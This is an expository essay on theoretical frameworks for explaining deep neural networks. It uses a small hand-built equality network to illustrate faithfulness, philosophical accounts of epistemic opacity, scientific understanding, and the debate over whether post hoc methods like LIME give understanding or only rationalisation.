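# Explaining deep neural networks in terms people can understand: theoretical frameworks

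## Neural networks and the questions an explanation answers

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small calculations, with numerical settings that a computer adjusts until the function does a job well, such as naming the bird in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. A *deep* network runs these calculations in several successive stages. Engineers can read every number inside such a network and still be unable to say why it produces its outputs. Researchers in two overlapping fields, explainable artificial intelligence and interpretability, try to provide such explanations. They have many techniques but agree much less about what the techniques are for. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that researchers disagree about what to explain, to whom, by what means and for what purpose. Theoretical work therefore starts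 with the question of what an explanation of a network would have to be.

### Units, weights and layers

The small calculations take place in *units*, also called neurons, though they only loosely resemble brain cells. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed simple function. A common one is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. The function's output is the unit's *activation* for that input. In a trained network, the activations change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

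Units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the output, and each "hidden" layer in between computes its activations from those of the layer before it. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A network with ReLU can compute things that no single weighted sum can, such as the distance between a and b, which is ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

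### A network small enough to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network of thirteen units that uses this trick. It takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of them 0 or 1, and treats them as two pairs. A pair is "same" if its members match and "different" if they don't. The output indicates whether the two pairs are both same or both different. The task comes from psychology, where researchers use versions of it with shapes and faces to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not yet succeeded.

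The first hidden layer of this equality network has four units, which compute

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Write d₁₂ for |x₁ − x₂|, which is 0 when the first pair is "same" and 1 when it is "different", and d₃₄ for |x₃ − x₄|. The first two units add up to d₁₂ and the other two to d₃₄. The next layer uses those sums to compute ReLU(d₁₂ − d₃₄), ReLU(d₃₄ − d₁₂), d₁₂ and d₃₄. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and applies ReLU once more:

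output = ReLU( |d₁₂ − d₃₄| − 0.99 (d₁₂ + d₃₄) )

An output of 0 means "alike" and anything above 0 means "not alike". Here are two runs in full.

| | Input (0, 0, 1, 0) | Input (1, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Total before the last ReLU | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0 |
| Meaning | not alike | alike |

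(The first hidden layer matches the input in both runs, but this isn't true for every input. For example, (1, 1, 0, 1) gives 0, 0, 0, 1.) Of the sixteen possible inputs, the eight that should be classified as "alike" all give 0 and the other eight all give 0.01, so the network is always correct.

### Training

Geiger and colleagues wrote the 36 weights of this network by hand, a third of them zeros. For most useful networks, nobody knows which weights would work, so a computer finds them by *training*. It starts with random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures how far off the outputs are. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how fast the error would grow or shrink if each weight were increased slightly. The computer adjusts each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error, then repeats the process with more examples, often millions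 of times.

As an example of one such step, suppose the last two weights in the equality network had the wrong sign, +0.99 instead of −0.99. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the output would be 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, when it should be 0. If the error is the square of the difference between the output and its target, its slope with respect to each of these weights is twice that difference times the incoming activation, or 2 × 1.98 × 1 = 3.96. The slope is positive, so the computer lowers both weights. With a step size of 0.1, they drop by 0.396 to 0.594, and the output falls to about 1.19. Further steps on this input move both weights closer to 0.

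With a shared value of 0, the network already gets all sixteen inputs right, since |d₁₂ − d₃₄| is 0 exactly when the pairs are alike. Any shared value above −1 and no higher than 0 would work, so getting the sixteen answers right is no reason to favour −0.99 over the rest of that range. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that people specify how models learn but not what models learn.

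The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are also neural networks, with vastly more weights and an arrangement called a transformer. The model cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to the numbers in every token's list. One part of the layer, called attention, computes how strongly each token should draw on the others and moves information between them accordingly. Another part, a block of ordinary units much like those above, works on each token's list separately. Because layers add to the list rather than overwrite it, the list at any depth is the sum of the starting list and everything the attention parts and unit blocks have contributed so far. This is one reason researchers find transformers convenient to analyze part by part. The model uses the final list to compute a probability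 for each possible next token. It writes text by choosing one, appending it, and repeating the process. Most of its training is predicting the next token in existing text.

### What the numbers leave open

A complete record of the equality network would contain 244 numbers, made up of its 36 weights and thirteen activations for each of the sixteen inputs. Anyone with that record would have every fact about what the network computes on those inputs. Geiger and colleagues open their paper by imagining neuroscientists in this position with the brain, able to record and alter any neural activity, and ask what they would still have to do to explain thought. Researchers can already record and alter nearly anything in artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power.

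Even a network of thirteen units takes work to explain. The record gives the exact value of the weight −0.99 but not its purpose, and 0 would work as well for the sixteen inputs. The likely reason for the weight is that the network is a cut-down version of one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), where the inputs are shapes and each shape is coded as two random numbers. The codes of two unlike shapes may be close together or far apart, so when both pairs of shapes are "different" the two distances usually differ as well, and |d₁₂ − d₃₄| alone would wrongly come out above 0. The same thing happens in the small network on the input (2, 0, 1, 0), where the distances are 2 and 1 and the gap between them is 1. Subtracting 0.99 × 3 brings the total below 0 and gives the correct answer, "alike", whereas weights of 0 would give the wrong one.

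That small piece of understanding was not among the 244 numbers. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same gap in networks of a more realistic size. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights that describe it completely, but people understand that description far less deeply. Even in the shapes task, according to *Causal Abstraction*, looking at weights set by training gives no insight into whether the network compares pair with pair, as the handmade one does.

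### Explanation targets

"Why does the network do that?" can be several questions. The *explanation target* is the fact that someone wants explained. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, uses the older term *explanandum* for the target and distinguishes it from the *explanans*, which is what the user receives. If the target is a classifier's classification of one photograph, the explanans might be a heatmap that marks the important regions. The same heatmap may be useless for a different target.

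The narrowest question is about a single output, such as why (0, 0, 1, 0) gave 0.01. One can answer by tracing the arithmetic down the table above, or by pointing out that the output would have been 0 if x₃ had been 0. Buchholz discusses an example of the second kind, in which a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Such statements can be true and useful but still explain rather little. In the equality network, changing any one of the four inputs flips the answer, so there was no special reason to single out x₃.

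A behaviour is a pattern over many inputs, such as the network outputting 0 whenever both pairs are "different", so a trace of a single run does not explain it. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in research on language models, between studies that trace how a model reaches its output for one query and studies that look for the parts of the model responsible for a capability, which researchers define by a set of queries.

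Someone might also want an explanation of the whole model that describes what every part does on any input. For a network of thirteen units, this explanation fits on a page. Nobody has produced one for a large language model, though some researchers still consider it the goal.

An explanation can also address why the network has these weights and not others. The equality network has its weights because three authors wanted an illustration. A trained network's weights come from its data and training procedure, so Buchholz separates a machine-learning *method*, which includes the learning process, from the *model* it produces. Why a network has its weights may be the question people can currently say most about. Lillicrap and Kording think that, for now, we understand networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn. But training code can hardly explain why a network classified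 one photograph as a grebe, since the same code could produce a bird classifier from photographs of birds and a tumour detector from medical scans. Methods that trace a behaviour to particular training examples come closer. Barez and colleagues do not count these as mechanistic, because the methods attribute the behaviour entirely to the data and skip the computation in between.

### Outside, inside and faithfulness

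The bank can produce its statement about income from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Barez and colleagues call this kind of study *behavioural* and reserve *mechanistic* for the study of the weights and activations that produce the output. Buchholz does not rank one above the other. An applicant with no technical background has little use for an account of the model's internal processes, but one interested in machine learning may reasonably want both kinds of explanation.

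That seems right about usefulness. But people go wrong when they treat an explanation of a model's behavior as an explanation of its internal computation. Two models with identical outputs can compute them in radically different ways, as Barez and colleagues warn, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails in new conditions.

If the equality network's four inputs are all 0 or 1, the two pairs are alike exactly when the number of 1s is even. The explanation "the network counts the 1s and checks whether the count is even" therefore fits all sixteen outputs, but it is false. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both produce only zeros in the first hidden layer, so no later unit can distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 4.

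The counting story lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches how the network produces its output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness, a notion taken from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), concerns the steps that lead to those outputs. To measure it, one runs the explanation alongside the network over a stated range of inputs and compares the intermediate values it predicts at each layer with the actual activations. The closer the match, the more faithful the explanation. Counting 1s matches the network's outputs perfectly but its intermediate activations badly.

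Faithfulness is also distinct from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights words in a text to "explain" a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, but the highlights don't reflect how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's approval nor their performance can measure faithfulness. Anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation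 simplifies, it will be wrong on some inputs, so the practical question is how faithful it is for a given model and range of cases.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of prediction. It holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The counting story passes this test if the related inputs consist of 0s and 1s, but it fails on (2, 0, 0, 0). That input contains no 1s, and zero is an even number, so counting predicts "alike", whereas the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, "not alike". Prediction can therefore expose a false account of the network's inner workings, but only if someone tests inputs for which the rival accounts predict different outputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that criteria already in use can rank the same explanations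 differently. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless one knows which measure and which inputs produced it.

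## Opacity: what is hidden and from whom

A system is *opaque* to a person who cannot account for its behaviour, even with access to its parts. The equality network is opaque to someone who has all 244 numbers but hasn't worked out that it compares one pair with the other. Philosophers have proposed more exact definitions, which differ in what a person must know before a system stops being opaque.

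### Knowing the relevant steps

Most of the debate starts from a definition that Humphreys (2008) wrote for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for knowing why to accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of those elements, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys had in mind simulations that do so many calculations, so fast, that no person or group could reproduce them.

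Whether a process is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant", which Humphreys allows to vary with the kind of process. He notes that one mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Relevance can also change with the mathematics available. If someone found a formula that solved a simulation's equations directly, the opacity would disappear, because nobody would need the intermediate calculations.

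By this definition, a process is also just as opaque to a person who knows all but one of the relevant steps as to a person who knows none. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, therefore argues that opacity comes in degrees, and Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Beisbart's version suits neural networks better because it allows an explanation to reduce opacity without removing it. It also requires understanding, which a list of known steps may not provide.

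### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three reasons why people may not understand a system. A company or government may keep it secret, people may lack the training to read it, or it may work on a scale and in a manner that human reasoning cannot match. Disclosure helps with secrecy and education with a lack of training, but neither does much about the mismatch between the system and human reasoning. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) sorts cases by who lacks knowledge of the system. Opacity is "shallow" if the people subject to a system don't know what it does, "standard black box" if the analysts don't know either, and "deep" if the analysts could not possibly know. Deep opacity is close to Humphreys's essential opacity.

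In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or ignorance and distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even experts can lack. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Each can be missing while the others are present. For example, cosmologists knew which function two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but discovered errors in the code only when they compared the results. A balloon-borne telescope's code can be correct while cosmic rays corrupt its data by flipping bits in the hardware.

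The equality network also shows the difference. Someone with functional transparency knows that it compares the two pairs, and someone with structural transparency knows which units compute d₁₂ and d₃₄. Now suppose the network runs on a chip that saves time by storing numbers in 8 bits. One such format has no value between 0.9375 and 1, so the chip stores 0.99 as 1. The output is then 0 for all sixteen inputs, so the network labels them all "alike". Someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly could not explain this result until they found out about the chip.

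Creel also criticises a suggestion in Humphreys's earlier work that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. People can read a log afterwards, so speed is not the obstacle. But the log may be too long to read in a lifetime, and even reading all of it may not reveal how the steps work together. Given the weights and an image, someone could trace the responses of thousands of units and predict the network's classification without learning why it was right or how much each unit contributed, so the network would still lack functional transparency.

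### Which properties make a network opaque?

Creel's account describes what is missing but not which property of networks causes the problem. Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, took up that question in 2024 and distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters (the weights and other learned numbers) resulted from the training data. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

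Other writers had attributed the opacity of deep networks to five properties. The networks are large, *continuous* (they compute with graded values instead of yes-or-no ones), and *nonlinear*. They are also *instrumental*, in that nobody assigned meanings to their internal parameters, and their training is *incremental*, in that it adjusts the parameters after each small batch of data.

To find out which properties make neural networks opaque, Søgaard adds properties to models that people already consider transparent. Removing one property from a network might not reveal a cause, because if two properties each make the network opaque, it stays opaque when only one is removed. One of the transparent models is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-else rules. The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence and weighs it with probabilities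 counted from the data.

Size passes this test for inference-opacity. A Naive Bayes classifier may classify a short film review as positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones. In longer reviews, the list of words that matter becomes too long to hold in short-term memory, so people can no longer follow this kind of explanation. Size doesn't make the classifier training-opaque, though, because each of its probabilities still comes from simple counting.

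Continuity fails the test because Naive Bayes is continuous and people find small versions easy to follow. Nonlinearity also fails because decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard gives the example of a rule that replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30, then multiplies the current value by 4 and adds 3 if that value is above 15. With a little work, people can see that the rule returns x when x is at most 15, 4x + 3 when x is above 15 and at most 30, and 12x + 19 when x is above 30.

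Instrumentality is more contentious. Humphreys later described deep networks as *representationally* opaque. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects this with Alvarado and Humphreys's earlier worry that a network's representations may have features that match no familiar concept in language and might stay unknowable. Søgaard replies that scientists use compound and unobserved variables all the time. Mass, for example, is the product of volume and density, but using it in a decision tree doesn't make the tree harder to follow. If a variable combines too many inputs in too complicated a way, the problem is again size. This reply works for small combinations, which people can understand from their formulas even without names for them, but it is unclear whether a large network's internal variables have short formulas.

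Incrementality cannot cause inference-opacity. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as training, the two networks would be equally hard to understand. Incrementality does matter to training-opacity, even in a tiny model. In a network with one weight w, whose output is simply w, each training example might move w halfway to a target. If w starts at 0 and the targets are 1 and then 0, w moves to 0.5 and back to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5, so the same data produce a different final weight. An average of the targets would be 0.5 in either order. With millions of examples and no record of their order, nobody can say how w got its value. Søgaard exempts the incremental algorithms that guarantee the same result for every order.

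Being large is therefore enough to make a model inference-opaque, and order-sensitive incremental training is enough to make it training-opaque. One objection is that networks are opaque because they have all these properties at once. Søgaard replies that online random forests (large collections of decision trees that learn incrementally) are also large, instrumental and incremental, yet people usually call them transparent. This reply fits poorly with Søgaard's claim that size alone makes a model opaque. The better evidence is that Søgaard found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, which led to the bold hypothesis that none exist.

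The hypothesis is only plausible if "size" means something other than the number of parameters. A linear model with a million inputs, all with weight 1, just adds up its inputs, and anyone can understand it. The rule "replace x with 3.9x(1 − x)" has only one parameter, but after fifty repetitions, starting values that differ only in the eighth decimal place can end up far apart. A person can check every step and still have no useful explanation of why the result was above one half. Opacity seems to depend on the length of the shortest accurate account of what the model does. If so, finding a better way to describe a network could make it less opaque without making it any smaller. Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, similarly argue that networks used as models of the brain are not intrinsically black boxes, and that cognitive scientists find them opaque because they lack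 a suitable theory.

### How far explanation methods help

If size is the problem, it isn't enough to replace a network's nonlinear parts with linear ones or its graded values with discrete ones. Nor is it enough to prune the network, since deleting nineteen of every twenty parameters from a network with a million leaves 50,000. Heatmaps of the important inputs are small enough to take in, but Søgaard cites research that found them unreliable. In general, the shorter an account, the more it is likely to get wrong. Søgaard expresses this trade-off as a search for the explanation E of a network N that makes the following sum as small as possible:

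discrepancy(E, N) + λ · size(E)

Here λ sets how much accuracy one will give up for brevity. The formula does not define discrepancy. If we compare only outputs, the false explanation that the equality network counts 1s is very short and has a discrepancy of 0 on the sixteen inputs.

Søgaard is less hopeful about training-opacity, and compares the problem to asking how someone came to be the person they are. An explanation would require a complete training history, which Søgaard estimates involves at least m × n² interactions for n parameters and m batches, or 10¹⁸ for a million of each. Predicting the final parameters from, say, fifty characteristics of the dataset would reduce the number to 50 million. That is still too many for a person to follow, and the prediction would leave out the steps by which the network learned.

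*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) instead traces the opacity of learning to three features of complex systems: feedback, sensitivity to starting conditions, and sensitivity to context. If that is right, engineers with a full record of the training could replay it but might still not know why a small early difference grew into a large one.

### Opaque to whom?

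Experts who inspect a model are only some of the people who deal with it. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) stresses that Humphreys's definition of opacity is relative to a person, and adds that a relevant element is one that person can cite to explain the output. Different people therefore need different elements.

Zednik's example is a bank's system for assessing loan risk. The teller who enters applications must know the format for dates of birth, and the employee who makes the decision must know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, and earlier applicants, whose records trained the system, want to know what personal data those records contain. A regulator has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. The engineers need to know the variables between input and output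 because they may have to change them. Zednik sorts these needs with a scheme of levels from cognitive science, and points out that for several of these people, making the system transparent means looking at the world it deals with rather than inside the system.

On this view, a false explanation can't make a system transparent, however satisfying it is, because opacity is a lack of knowledge and nobody can know something false. An applicant who is satisfied with the wrong reason for a refusal still faces an opaque system.

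Unlike its size, a network's opacity depends partly on who is examining it and with what tools. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity does not arise from the limitations of any person. The objection has some force, since a network that no human can understand seems to owe its opacity to the network itself. But opacity can be relative to human abilities even when no human can overcome it, just as a boulder that no one can lift is too heavy relative to human strength. Zednik reads Humphreys's "impossible" as practical impossibility, relative to a person's time, money and computing power, so better methods can reduce what is impossible.

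### Four hard cases

The definitions can be tried on a large language model whose developer has published the weights, a linear model with a million different weights, a decision tree with about a million endpoints, and a human colleague.

| | Essentially opaque (Humphreys) | Functionally opaque (Creel) | Inference-opaque (Søgaard) | Training-opaque (Søgaard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with published weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
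| Linear model, a million inputs | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No, if the order of the data is irrelevant |
| Very large decision tree | As a whole, yes; for one output, no | Probably | Yes | Usually not |
| Human colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Publishing a model's weights ends one kind of secrecy but doesn't explain what the model does, so the verdicts in the first row seem right. However, they leave out that outside researchers can now record and alter the model's activations, which they could not do through a chat window. Beisbart's degrees of opacity allow for this change, because the model is now easier to understand, at least for people with the necessary skills and computers, even though it is as opaque as before to a loan applicant.

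Definitions of opacity disagree about the linear model. Reading its weights at one per second would take more than eleven days without sleep, and nobody could keep them in mind. But each input's contribution is just its weight times its value, the sort of thing Creel finds missing in neural networks. The philosopher John Zerilli would call the model intelligible, because one can inspect it piece by piece, but not fathomable, because one cannot take it in all at once. Calling the model simply "opaque" is implausible, since how easily it can be explained depends on the explanation target. The effect of raising one input by 1 is exact and takes a second to look up, but there may be no short answer to why the total came out high if thousands of small contributions add up to it.

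The tree is nearly the opposite case. A balanced tree with 2²⁰ endpoints, a little over a million, reaches each output after twenty yes-or-no questions, so anyone can read off why it refused a particular loan. But the effect of changing one answer depends on all the others, and twenty questions about one applicant reveal almost nothing about the rest of the tree. Creel warns against treating a single path as if it were the whole model. Søgaard's definition is consistent with that warning because it requires reasons "in general", but it therefore classes the tree as opaque even to an applicant who has a complete explanation of the refusal. Under Zednik's definition, the tree is transparent to the applicant but opaque to a regulator looking for discrimination across all applicants.

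Søgaard's example of the colleague is a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. Mary may now diagnose the condition partly by eyebrows without knowing it. Introspection is unreliable, so asking her won't settle the matter, and she may have forgotten the patients who taught her the association. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, because one can print out everything a network computes. This overstates the case, because Søgaard's own test is whether an expert can say why the network gives its outputs, and a printout of a billion multiplications doesn't enable anyone to do that. A network is still easier to investigate than Mary, since one could erase the eyebrows from a photograph, run the network again, and compare the results.

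Still, people are plausibly opaque by these definitions, and colleagues rely on one another anyway. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) uses the similarity between human and AI opacity to argue that scientists can take responsibility for relying on an AI system without knowing its inner workings. Colleagues may seem more transparent than they are because they answer questions with reasons, which other people know how to use and challenge. Mary, for example, would probably cite the patient's shallow breathing, but she might be wrong about what persuaded her.

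## Understanding: what a simplified explanation can give

When a patient asks a doctor why she diagnosed sleep apnoea, the doctor gives a short reason that leaves out nearly everything that happened in her brain. Explanations of neural networks are also usually much simpler than the network, and false in places. People disagree about whether such explanations let anyone understand a network, partly because they disagree about what understanding is.

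### What understanding requires

Philosophers separate understanding *why* something is the case from understanding a whole subject, such as the climate. Most of the debate about networks concerns understanding why. Theories of it vary, so Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, draws five broad conditions from them. To understand why something is the case, a person must:

- have an explanation of it, which includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and nothing irrelevant;
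- have the right explanation, or at least one that fits the evidence in the most important respects;
- accept the explanation;
- have good reason to accept it;
- be able to draw inferences from it.

The equality network's 244 numbers give information about the network but don't explain it. A list of its sixteen outputs doesn't explain it either, though it allows perfect prediction. A student who has memorised the sentence "the network compares one pair with the other" has a correct explanation but may be unable to use it. Alison Hills, whose theory Beisbart draws on, holds that people who understand something can put the explanation in their own words, infer the outcome from it, and do the same for slightly different cases.

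People can also learn to predict without having an explanation. A forecaster who has watched a weather network for years may sense which conditions will lead it to predict a thunderstorm. Beisbart would say that the forecaster has some understanding of the weather as a subject but does not understand why the storm occurs.

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how much an explanation explains. J. D. Trout pointed out in 2002 that people have felt the same intellectual satisfaction with explanations that explain very little by present standards. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people overtrust systems that seem transparent, and they showed in a user study that explanations can deceive even when they follow the field's best practice.

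### Working out what would happen

Much of the recent work on the ability to use an explanation goes back to *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003), whose central notion is *intelligibility*. In de Regt's later wording, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, anyone who grasps that the equality network works with differences can see without calculating that (5, 5, 1, 0) must give the same output as (0, 0, 1, 0), because adding 5 to both members of a pair leaves their difference unchanged. What makes a theory intelligible depends on the scientists' skills. Some physicists rely on pictures and others on mechanisms, and de Regt finds no single quality that made theories intelligible throughout the history of physics.

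De Regt holds that people understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, objects that a just-so story could meet these requirements. The counting story about the equality network is a good example, since it is consistent, easy to use and right about all sixteen outputs. De Regt could exclude it by also requiring explanations to fit the activations.

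James Woodward's theory of causal explanation gives a sharper reason to exclude the counting story. According to Woodward, an explanation should let people answer the question "what if things had been different?", where the difference results from an intervention on one variable. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the first hidden unit of the equality network has an activation of 1. If this is set to 0 and the later units run as usual, anyone who knows that the network compares pairs can predict that it will now treat the first pair as "same" and the second still as "different", so its answer should change to "not alike". The network does give that answer, with an output of 0.01. Someone who believes the counting story would expect no change, because the input still contains two 1s.

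In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner combine these ideas. They hold that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how to do so. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, as opacity does for Beisbart.

### Whether understanding must rest on truths

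Hills requires the explanation to be true. But students who learn Newtonian mechanics seem to gain some understanding of why objects fall, although the theory is strictly false. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, concludes that the crucial condition is intelligibility rather than truth, and therefore accepts idealised and even fictional models. Beisbart leaves the dispute open and excludes only explanations that are wrong in every respect.

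The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose someone explains the equality network by saying it outputs |d₁₂ − d₃₄|, the gap between the two differences. This is false because it leaves out the final subtraction, but the omission never changes an answer when the inputs are 0s and 1s. Those who insist on truth can reply that a person still learns something true from this explanation, namely that the gap determines the answer for these inputs. Both sides still need a way to distinguish this useful falsehood from the counting story, which also gives all sixteen answers correctly.

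### The rationalisation objection

The dispute matters in practice because many popular methods are *post hoc*. They leave the network unchanged and build a second, simpler model to explain it. The standard example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports which parts of the input have the largest weights.

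One can do something similar by hand for the equality network's output on (0, 0, 1, 0), scoring "not alike" as 1 and "alike" as 0. Changing any one input gives "alike". If one uses only these four altered copies, the sum "1 minus the number of changed inputs" matches the network exactly, and all four inputs appear to matter equally. If one uses all sixteen combinations of inputs, counted equally, the best fit is a constant 0.5 with a weight of 0 on every input, so none appears to matter. Neither sum resembles the network's computation.

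Critics conclude that such explanations are rationalisations, like the respectable reason a person invents after acting on a worse one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The explanation is a model that does not compute the same function as the network.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs from the network.
3. A model that differs from the network in these ways cannot provide much understanding of it.
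4. Therefore, post hoc explanations do not provide much understanding of networks.

The first two steps are hard to deny. If a simple model matched the network on every input, people could use the simple model and discard the network. Some critics go further than the conclusion above. Boris Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that post hoc explanations produce only "ersatz understanding". According to Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), Cynthia Rudin argued that because these explanations "must be wrong", people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions.

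### Idealised models

The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that the third step would also discredit much of science. Scientific models often contain *idealisations*, deliberate falsehoods that make important dependencies clear. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. The law is derived by assuming that the molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false of real gases, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for them, is more accurate. Students who learn the ideal gas law still gain some understanding of gases.

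Fleisher argues that LIME misrepresents networks in the same helpful ways. Its weighted sum is simple enough to understand. Setting some influences to zero also indicates that they make no important difference, much as the gas law does by leaving out the attraction between molecules. In one well-known case, LIME's greyed-out images showed that a classifier was using snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies.

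Idealisations can also leave out factors that do make a difference, so that people can concentrate on one pattern. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours. LIME similarly ignores large changes to the input. Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who can use the information that a slightly higher income would have been enough to get the loan.

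The reply defeats the objection as a general argument, because a model can differ from its target in both function and output and still provide understanding. But it does not show that any particular explanation provides understanding. An idealisation is harmless only if what it distorts does not matter to the question being asked, and someone must be able to check that.

Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law stops working and why. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the law overestimates the pressure by only about 0.4% in a 25-litre container but by about 60% in a quarter-litre one, according to the van der Waals equation. Someone who knows what the equality network's weights do can likewise work out where the claim that it outputs |d₁₂ − d₃₄| stops being accurate. But this requires already understanding the network, and users of post hoc methods lack that understanding.

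Fleisher replies that scientists have no independent access to bat evolution either, and judge their models by how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. This is a fair reply, and networks are far easier to experiment on than bats. Someone who has the weighted sum for (0, 0, 1, 0) can change two inputs and find that the network outputs "not alike" again, whereas the sum gives −1. The sum is therefore useful for finding which single change would flip the output, but not for predicting the effect of larger changes. Even a perfect fit would not show how the network gets from inputs to outputs, so LIME can at best help people understand what an output depends on.

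Fleisher acknowledges that such checks have had mixed results. LIME and SHAP, another method that scores inputs, often pick different features as the most important for the same output, and people can manipulate the results of some methods. Sullivan notes the same criticisms and replies that science has never demanded strict truth, but treats separating idealisations from deceptive "explanations" as a separate task. The deception can be unintentional, and Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces some of it to technical limitations and human biases.

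The analogy with gases is weakest for the people who receive the explanations. A physics student knows that molecules take up space and so does not take the gas model's zero volume literally. But an applicant who reads that employment history contributed nothing to a bank's refusal has no reason to suspect a simplification. For that reader, the explanation is simply false unless the bank states how far it holds.

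### Explaining networks by their reasons

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the explanations people give. Judges and officials explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli argues that if this kind of explanation is good enough for a human decision-maker, it should normally be good enough for a machine that does the same job, since nobody can fully follow the inner workings of either.

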